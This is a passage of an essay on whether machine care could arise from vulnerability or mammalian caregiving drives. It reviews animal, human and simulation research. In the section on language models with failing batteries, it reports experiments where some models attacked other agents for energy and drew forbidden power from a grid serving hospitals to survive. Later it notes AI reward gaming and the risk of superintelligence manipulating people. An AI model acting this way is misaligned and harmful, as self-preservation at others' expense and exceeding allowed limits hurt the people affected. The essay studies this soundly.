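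But the decoder learns only how hungry the partner is. Training adjusts it to estimate the agent's own energy as accurately as possible, and *w* is not part of that calculation. The researchers fixed *w* at 0.5 beforehand. They also trained some possessors that received the same kind of decoded estimate as an input but had no coupling, and their episodes lasted only 342 steps on average.

An agent that could adjust *w* for its own benefit would probably lower it. Sanyal's helper ended up with less energy than the agent that kept its food, so an agent trying only to maintain its own energy would do better with *w* at zero. The account that traces concern for others to bodily regulation also doesn't explain why an agent regulating its own body would care about another's.

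Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, proves a more general result about a learner that tries only to maximise its own reward. Whatever learning method it uses, the learner will develop in exactly the same way in any two worlds that look the same to it, respond to its actions in the same way and give it the same rewards, even if different outcomes harm somebody else in each. For example, a glass of water might relieve Anna's thirst in one world and make her ill in the other, without any sign of this reaching the learner.

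The proof takes one line, because the harm doesn't appear in the calculations that change the learner. Balogh also checked the result by reversing every harm label in a simulated world, and training produced an identical policy. The resulting learner is indifferent rather than malicious. It almost never gave anyone poisoned water, but only because it almost never gave anyone water, and it often left people's requests unanswered. Its inputs included information about their thirst, but like Yoshida and Man's possessors with cognitive empathy, it had no reason to use that information.

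Vulnerability alone doesn't get around the theorem. Giving the learner a battery changes what its own reward depends on, but if the battery has nothing to do with Anna, the learner's training will still be the same whether the water helps or harms her. Balogh concludes that a learner needs information that depends on what happens to the other person. It also needs a judgement of which outcomes are bad, which either somebody builds in or the learner acquires by finding that other people's outcomes affect its own reward.

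Balogh notes that the theorem doesn't rule out care arising from richer training, or show that what a language model has learned about care has no effect. Its assumptions are close to its conclusion, so it also doesn't show how often real learners meet them. But it does rule out the simplest hope, that a learner with only its own body to maintain will come to care about other people's welfare if we make it clever enough.

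### Could a mortal agent need other people?

The remaining possibility is that an agent's survival depends on others. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) give the most developed version of this argument in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. They acknowledge that a drive for self-preservation doesn't by itself explain concern for others, and they try to explain what else is needed.

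They begin with an agent that can die, meaning it can enter a state that no action will get it out of. To avoid such states for as long as possible, it should keep its options open. Researchers measure this with empowerment, which is roughly how many different futures an agent can bring about. A robot that can reliably choose which of eight rooms to be in has an empowerment of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If it breaks down and can only stay where it is, its empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero.

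Other agents affect how many options the robot has. A person can open a locked door for it or repair its wheels, so it has a reason to keep that person healthy and able to act. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that a vulnerable agent doesn't fully control its own body, so the boundary between itself and the rest of the world is a matter of degree. The agent may come to treat a partner who coordinates reliably with it as part of itself.

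The argument about useful partners is sound, but it makes care depend on usefulness. In Balogh's simulated world, a learner can earn 3 points' worth of thanks by bringing someone water. If it can earn more from its own task and faces no penalty for ignoring the request, it does better to ignore it. Similarly, a robot that protected its mechanic to keep itself working would lose that reason once it learned to repair itself. People most want powerful AI systems to care about them, but those systems may need people least.

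The idea of an expanding self is more promising, because people seem to become attached to those they coordinate with. But an agent that came to care this way would favour reliable partners, and some people who most need care are confused, uncooperative or too ill to respond. Christov-Moore and colleagues also write that an agent may depend on others keeping their "integrity and controllability", but an AI that values people's controllability could easily be valuing the wrong thing about them.

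They cite two kinds of simulation in support. They accept that in Yoshida and Man's, agents helped only when the partner's needs were part of their own drive. In the other, an agent that sought as much variety as possible in its future actions and states gave up some of its own freedom to let a pet move around more, though nobody had given it a goal of helping the pet. However, the agent's representation included the pet's states. If the variety it sought included variety in what the pet did, a trapped pet would have reduced its reward. That would also be a form of coupling, introduced implicitly by the designer's choice of which states to count.

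Still, Yoshida and Man's experiments weren't a fair test of whether dependence can lead to care. Their simulation ended for both agents when either one starved, so even an uncoupled agent's survival depended on its partner's. But agents were rewarded for reducing the drive, not for staying alive, so an agent that was already well fed gained little from prolonging its life by feeding its partner.

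The open field gave the agents a better reason to keep each other alive, since either might later need rescuing. But the training reduced the value of a reward by 1% for every step of delay, so a reward 1,000 steps away was worth less than a ten-thousandth of an immediate one. Since each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, it had almost no reason to save a partner so that the partner could rescue it later. Agents that plan over longer periods might learn to rescue each other without coupling, though they could stop as soon as rescuing no longer increased their own reward.

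### Language models with failing batteries

Unlike these simulated agents, which start from nothing, language models have learned from a huge amount of human writing about hunger, death and kindness. Giving them a body to protect might therefore bring out care that they had already learned.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a simulated world where they lost energy at every step and died when they ran out. In one test, two adjacent agents had 20 units of energy each, and there was no food. They could share energy or attack to take it. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and never shared, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared in 83.3% and never attacked. Some other models did neither. Judging by the percentages, each model probably had only about six trials, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

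Both models faced the same danger, so the danger can't explain why one attacked and the other shared. Their training presumably explains much of the difference. When the researchers presented the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%, so the description mattered too.

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, tested 11 models in groups of four identical agents. Each agent lost one unit of power per turn and had to last 13 turns. It could draw power from a shared battery, give some of its own to another agent, or take power from a grid that, according to the instructions, supplied hospitals and homes. Even when power was scarce, all four could survive by taking equal shares of the battery. Yet the agents gave each other almost no power, and many took power from the grid, sometimes even when they already had enough to survive.

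The researchers then gave the agents two more internal states. A "guilt" level rose when an agent used the forbidden grid, and a "satisfaction" level rose when it gave power away or spent time with other agents. When either level got high enough, the program described it to the agent in words. This reduced harmful acts by up to 54% and increased cooperation more than tenfold, though there had been almost no cooperation before. Again, the improvement came when designers connected the agent's internal state to how it treated others. The descriptions may also have worked as hints, since a language model's training text includes descriptions of how guilty people are supposed to behave.

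These experiments are weaker evidence about vulnerability than they look. The models only read that their energy was low, and nothing happened to the computers running them. Someone who thinks vulnerability leads to care could fairly object that the models had no condition of their own to protect. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

A better experiment would let the weight *w* evolve. Researchers could start with populations of vulnerable agents whose *w* is zero, let their descendants inherit it with small random changes, and have the agents that survive longest leave the most descendants. In some populations, adults would depend on one another for rescue, while in others they could look after themselves but would have helpless young. If *w* rose among the adults who needed rescuing, and they still helped partners who could never repay them,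 that would be good evidence that care can arise from vulnerability. If *w* rose only where there were young to feed, vulnerability would seem to explain why infants need care more than why anyone provides it.

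## What faults of mammalian care might a machine inherit?

If either route produces a machine that cares about people much as mammals care about one another, many people could still come to harm. Mammals often ignore strangers in trouble, abandon young they lack the resources to raise, and attack anyone who seems to threaten the ones they love. They can also become too upset by another's suffering to help.

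Some of these faults probably come from the drive to give care, and others from sharing another's feelings. A designer may not need both, and leaving one out could remove its faults.

### Helping only familiar kinds

Rats that learn to free a trapped companion won't do it for every rat. Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, gave white rats 12 daily chances to release either another white rat or a black-and-white rat of a different strain. How many learned to do so depended on whom they had lived with:

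| Free white rat's company | Trapped rat | Learned to free it |
|---|---|---|
| White rats only | White cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| White rats only | White stranger | 10 of 12 |
| White rats only | Black-and-white stranger | 4 of 16 |
| Two weeks with one black-and-white rat | That same rat | 5 of 7 |
| Two weeks with one black-and-white rat, then a white one | Black-and-white stranger | 8 of 12 |
| Black-and-white rats from birth | Black-and-white stranger | 5 of 8 |
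| Black-and-white rats from birth | White stranger | 1 of 8 |

An innate preference for their own strain can't explain this, because white rats that grew up in black-and-white families mostly ignored other white rats. The one exception was the only rat in its group that had been around another white rat after its eyes opened. After living with just one black-and-white rat, most white rats helped strangers of that strain. But the groups were small, and the fostered rats were unusually anxious. The review *In search of prosociality in rodents* also reports that only four of seven studies found differences between strains or levels of familiarity.

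Brain activity in rats suggests that their bias toward helping their own group arises in the nucleus accumbens. In *Neural correlates of ingroup bias for prosociality in rats* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Breton and colleagues, 2021), six of eight rats learned to free a cagemate of their own strain from a tube, and none of eight learned to free a stranger of an unfamiliar strain. On the last day, the researchers latched the tube shut and measured the free rats' brain activity. The insula and anterior cingulate were more active than in untested rats whichever strain was trapped. The nucleus accumbens was more active only when the trapped rat was a cagemate, and it was the only region whose activity correlated with how often a rat had helped. In other rats, accumbens activity rose as they approached a trapped stranger of their own strain, but not one of the unfamiliar strain.

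Rats seem to register a foreign rat's distress without being moved to help, which suggests the bias lies mostly in the drive to give care. But the evidence is correlational and comes from male rats, and the accumbens may have been responding to the prospect of company.

The bias also seems to develop with age. In *Neural activation associated with outgroup helping in adolescent rats*, Breton, Eisner and colleagues (2022) found that six of eight adolescents regularly freed rats of the unfamiliar strain, while none of 16 adults did. The adolescents could tell the strains apart, since they play-fought with freed cagemates but mostly sniffed the strangers. However, only four of 13 adolescents regularly freed cagemates, so some of the apparent generosity may have been curiosity.

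Shared feeling is biased in people too. *The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy* describes an experiment by Grit Hein and colleagues in which people's insula responded more to the pain of someone from the same sporting team. The stronger this response, the more willing people were to take on some of that person's pain. When a rival was in pain, the ventral striatum, part of the reward system, became more active instead.

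People can feel less concern for political opponents even when they understand their feelings just as well. In *Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals*, Casey, Vanman and Barlow (2023) asked American and British participants about people with troubles such as a sprained ankle. In the first of four studies, liberals rated their concern at 6.74 out of 10 for a fellow liberal and 4.77 for a conservative. Conservatives rated theirs at 6.65 for a fellow conservative and 5.95 for a liberal, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group was significantly worse at imagining how an opponent felt. Across all four studies, with 4,737 people, participants felt less concern for opponents. The gap was larger among liberals, partly because they judged the other side's morals more harshly.

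People generally think outsiders have human feelings, but they judge those feelings less favourably. *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution* (Enock, Tipper and Over, 2021) reports 13 experiments with 1,690 people, in which participants attributed fewer kind emotions and more unkind ones to outsiders. A machine could therefore recognise that everyone has feelings and still wrongly assume that some people's are less kind.

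A machine may also learn partiality from human writing, even if it copies no mammalian circuit. In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) told language models to adopt an identity, such as a person from France, and rate how strongly someone else had felt an emotion. The models tended to give higher ratings when the two identities matched. The gap was largest in a model with 8 billion parameters and small or absent in a related model with 70 billion. Because the models were role-playing, they may have been imitating human bias rather than showing their own. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) instead varied the user's identity, across 315 combinations of age, culture and gender, and four models still responded unevenly.

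### Mothers who give up

Hinton's example of a mother controlled by her baby assumes a devotion that real mothers don't always have. Great ape mothers come fairly close, and some carry a dead infant for days, but human mothers are more likely to abandon a newborn. In her Natural History essay *Mothers and Others*, Hrdy links this to cooperative breeding. If human mothers evolved to depend on help raising their young, their commitment should vary with how much help they expect. Other wild primates rarely abandon their infants, and the only ones that do so nearly as often as humans are also cooperative breeders.

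Hrdy adds in her lecture *The Past, Present, and Future of the Human Family* that abandonment and infanticide increase when people lack other forms of birth control. In *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, Hrgović (2025) puts reduced care, neglect and infanticide on a single continuum and attributes them to pressures such as poverty, stress and lack of support. On this view, parents who can't raise every child leave more descendants if they sometimes stop investing in one. But Hrgović assumes that such behaviour is adaptive, and an exhausted, hungry mother might also neglect her baby simply because she can't cope.

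Rodents provide evidence for both explanations. *Pre-breeding food restriction promotes the optimization of parental investment in house mice* reports that mothers short of food before breeding reduced their litters, which helped the remaining pups and helped the mothers stay in good condition. The researchers saw no mother kill a pup, but they found neglected pups outside the nest and others partly eaten. Well-fed mothers also lost pups, but their condition and that of their remaining pups worsened. *Evolution of Litter Size* reports that hamsters and wood rats in harsh conditions may kill pups selectively, so that they invest less in sons.

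*Killing behaviors in rodents* (d'Isa, Bebas and colleagues, 2026) reports that European hamster mothers on a diet of maize ate their pups, and pup survival fell from about 80% to under 5%. The original experiments traced the problem to a lack of vitamin B3, and adding the vitamin restored much of the mothers' care. It's hard to see any strategy in this behavior, because a mother that eats almost her whole litter isn't saving resources for the rest.

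Conditional care seems to come from other needs competing with the care drive, as in the virgin mice that attacked pups when hungry. It doesn't require shared feeling. A machine has no later offspring to save resources for, so a designer has no reason to copy an evolved rule for giving up on some young. But any machine has limited time and energy, and one that must maintain its own condition has another reason to stop helping.

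### Violence on someone's behalf

Virgin female laboratory mice seldom attack adult intruders, but nursing mothers often do. Their pups may well be in danger. Hrdy became known for studying Hanuman langurs, a kind of monkey. According to The New York Review of Books, males that take over a langur group kill all the infants under six months old, which makes the mothers fertile again sooner.

Females kill other mothers' young too. *A Direct Observation of Infanticide by a Female Free‐Ranging Dog* cites a comparison by Dieter Lukas and Elise Huchard in which observers had seen this in 89 of 289 mammal species. The most likely explanation is that killing them leaves more resources for the killer's own offspring, so a mother's devotion to her own infant can lead her to kill another mother's.

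A designer might be able to copy parental care without copying the attacks. In 2017, Koichi Hashikawa and colleagues found that silencing a group of cells in the ventromedial hypothalamus, which is outside the MPOA, made female mice attack less, and that activating the cells provoked attacks. Within the MPOA, stimulating one branch of the parental galanin cells made males fight each other less.

The human evidence is more indirect. In 2011, Jennifer Hahn-Holbrook and colleagues had women compete against a rude opponent and punish her with bursts of noise. Breastfeeding mothers chose louder and longer bursts than formula-feeding mothers or women without children, and their blood pressure was lower. The researchers think breastfeeding reduces mothers' stress, which makes them readier to defend themselves and their babies. But the mothers had chosen how to feed their babies, so the groups may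 have differed in other ways.

Feeling for someone can also lead to aggression when there is no infant to protect. In a 2014 experiment, Anneke Buffone and Michael Poulin told people about a student who was short of money and competing with a stranger for a small prize. Participants decided how much painfully hot sauce the stranger had to eat. They chose more when they had read that the student was distressed about money, although the stranger had done nothing wrong.

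Leaving out the attack circuit wouldn't be enough to make a caring machine peaceful. If its score included the student's distress but not the rival's pain, an ordinary planner could find that hurting the rival would improve the score. Counting both people's welfare would remove most of that incentive. The machine might still use force to stop a murder, but it would have a reason to use as little as possible.

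### Too upset to help

Decety and colleagues write that personal distress often leads to avoidance. This may be why the rats crouched in a corner while a companion received shocks. Anxiety also seems to have delayed helping in Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues' 2014 experiment. Among the rats that learned to free another, those that had been more anxious beforehand generally took more days to start doing so.

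Tania Singer, Olga Klimecki and colleagues have tried to separate shared distress from compassion by training people in each. In a 2014 study, women watched videos of human suffering before and after the training. After they practised sharing others' pain, the videos made them feel worse, and their insula and part of their cingulate responded more. They then practised compassion by cultivating warm wishes towards others. Their negative feelings returned to about the earlier level, their positive feelings increased, and the videos produced more activity in different regions, including the ventral striatum. A control group that trained their memory didn't show these changes.

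This is fairly good evidence that concern needn't feel like the suffering it responds to. But everyone in the main group learned to share pain before they trained in compassion, so the study doesn't show what compassion training alone would have done. It also measured feelings rather than whether anyone withdrew or helped.

Singer's later ReSource project, in which participants spent three months on each of several kinds of mental training, came closer to testing that. Anne Böckler and colleagues reported in 2018 that altruistic behaviour increased after training in compassion and similar feelings, but not after training in attention or perspective-taking. But a meta-analysis by Ute Kreplin and colleagues that year found that meditation had only limited effects on how people treat others. Compassion increased only in studies where the meditation teacher was also one of the study's authors,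 or where the comparison group was waiting for training.

Overload comes mainly from shared feeling, and a designer may be able to avoid it by changing what the machine is rewarded for. In the formula for Byrnes's compassion circuit, the reward is negative whenever a friend is miserable. A machine might work in a hospital ward where each patient's feeling is −0.8 and good care could raise it to −0.5. If the patients' feelings count at half strength, good care raises the machine's reward from −0.4 to −0.25. The machine could get a higher reward, 0, by leaving and thinking about something else.

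The designer could instead reward improvement, so that the same care earned 0.15. The score would also have to fall whenever a patient got worse, or the machine could gain by hurting patients and then comforting them. But then the machine would avoid the dying, who get worse however well it treats them. A better score would compare how each patient feels with how they would have felt without the machine. This would remove the reason to avoid the dying, but the machine would have to estimate how patients would have felt without it, which nobody can observe.

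### Is empathy a bad moral guide?

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that people would behave better if they relied less on feeling what others feel. He compares empathy to a spotlight because it directs attention to a few people, usually ones who are nearby, attractive or similar to the observer. It is also insensitive to numbers, so one trapped child may move us more than a thousand children at risk from a preventable disease. He recommends compassion guided by reasoning about benefits and harms.

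An experiment published by Dan Batson and colleagues in 1995 supports him. Participants heard about Sheri, a seriously ill girl on a waiting list for treatment, and could move her ahead of children with a stronger claim. About a third of those told to stay objective did so, compared with nearly three-quarters of those who had imagined how she felt. Sharing or imagining one person's feelings can make people less fair to everyone else.

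Some critics reply that Bloom makes his case too easy by defining empathy so narrowly. Many people already use the word for the compassion he recommends. The psychologist Jamil Zaki adds that people have some control over when they empathise, so they can learn to direct their empathy towards different people. *Using performance art to promote intergroup prosociality* gives some support to this. In the control group, 84% of participants hugged someone from their own group and 70% hugged someone from another group. Among participants led to believe that empathy is unlimited, the figure was 86% for both groups. A hug requires little sacrifice, though, and a change of belief might have less effect when helping requires more.

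Compassion is partial too, which is a more serious problem for Bloom. Casey and colleagues measured concern by having people rate how sympathetic, warm and compassionate they felt, and these ratings were lower for political opponents. Replacing shared distress with compassion may therefore prevent overload without making anyone fairer. Bloom's proposal relies heavily on reasoning to compare Sheri with children who aren't in view.

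That is encouraging for machines, because they can easily count. But a machine that reasons impartially still needs a reason to care about the result. Bloom thinks compassion can supply that reason without shared pain, and the training studies suggest he may be right. Yet the kidney donors responded to a stranger's pain much as they did to their own, which suggests that shared feeling may still contribute to unusually generous help.

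### Helping people until they can't cope

A caring machine could also harm people by doing too much for them. The AI researcher Stuart Russell warns of "enfeeblement", in which people lose the knowledge they need to run their civilisation because machines do everything. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) thinks the greater danger is that people will lose their ability to care about things. Rousse builds on Brian Christian's suggestion that powerful AI might look after us badly, by spoiling us.

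Rousse treats caring as a set of skills that weaken without practice: noticing what matters to us, putting it into words, committing ourselves without knowing how things will turn out, and working with others by making requests and keeping promises. If a woman quarrelled with her sister, an AI could spare her an unpleasant evening by writing a perfect apology for her. But struggling to write it herself might help her discover what she was sorry for. Rousse would have the AI ask questions that help her find the words.

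This argument is plausible, but it's philosophical, and Rousse offers no measurements of what happens to people who rely on such machines. People have also given up many tasks without caring less about life. Washing machines, for example, presumably left them more time for their families. The risk seems greatest for tasks that people learn from only by doing them.

Good parents face the same problem when a child struggles with her shoelaces. They let her keep trying, although tying them for her would end her frustration immediately. A machine whose reward depended only on how the child felt at that moment would tie them every time. So overprotection can come from sharing someone's present feelings too readily, or from a care drive that gives no weight to what that person will be able to do later.

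Weaning gives mammals a crude safeguard against care that keeps the young dependent. A mother eventually pushes her young away from the milk, often while they are still demanding it. In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers explained this conflict by pointing out that she can use the resources for other offspring. Limited resources, which lead some mothers to abandon infants, therefore also push healthy young towards independence. A machine with unlimited patience and energy would lack that pressure, so its designer would have to make it care about people's growing abilities.

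But a machine that withholds help for someone's own good exercises power over them. Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, use the image of a shepherd, who protects the flock and sometimes culls it, and warn that a superior AI might "domesticate" humans by manipulating their preferences or restricting their autonomy. Letting people refuse help, and ask for more of it, would reduce this danger, though some people would then choose to be spoiled.

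### Can a designer keep the care and leave out the faults?

An optimist would say that most of these faults are accidents of evolution. Natural selection favoured parents who put their own young first, but an engineer can design a machine to give a stranger's welfare the same weight as a friend's. A machine may not need to share others' distress if it has another reason to help them. Its compassion may also extend further than its designers planned. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that language models trained on documents about animal welfare that never mentioned humans showed more compassion towards humans than models trained on documents about urban density. The difference persisted after further training. However, the evidence covers only what the models wrote, not what they would give up to help anyone.

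A pessimist would reply that some of the faults will return because they solve real problems. A machine can't attend to everyone at once, so it needs some way to choose. If it helped everyone who seemed distressed, some people would fake distress to exploit it. Animals that favour familiar companions are harder to exploit, and a machine that learned whom to trust might end up with its own version of the friend-or-enemy setting.

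Bias in human brains may be particularly hard to isolate. In *A Meta‐Analysis of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies*, Sng, Lim and colleagues (2026) pooled brain-scan studies that compared responses to people's own groups and other groups, including 30 studies of empathy. They concluded that several pathways are involved and that the pattern depends on the groups and the task, so someone who copied the human system closely couldn't count on removing its bias by deleting one part. A machine with something like fear for itself might also become less fair when threatened. In *The Impact of Incidental Fear on Empathy Towards In-Group and Out-Group Pain* (2025), briefly frightening Chinese participants with unpleasant pictures of animals reduced their concern for people of another race in pain.

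Liars may be an easier problem to solve than a pessimist thinks, because trusting someone is different from caring about them. In Byrnes's formula, learning that a man faked an injury should change the machine's estimate of how he feels, but not the weight it gives his feelings. The machine could then refuse him money and still call an ambulance if he later broke his leg. In mammals, distrust often turns into indifference or spite, but a designer could keep the estimate and the weight separate and check whether training had linked them.
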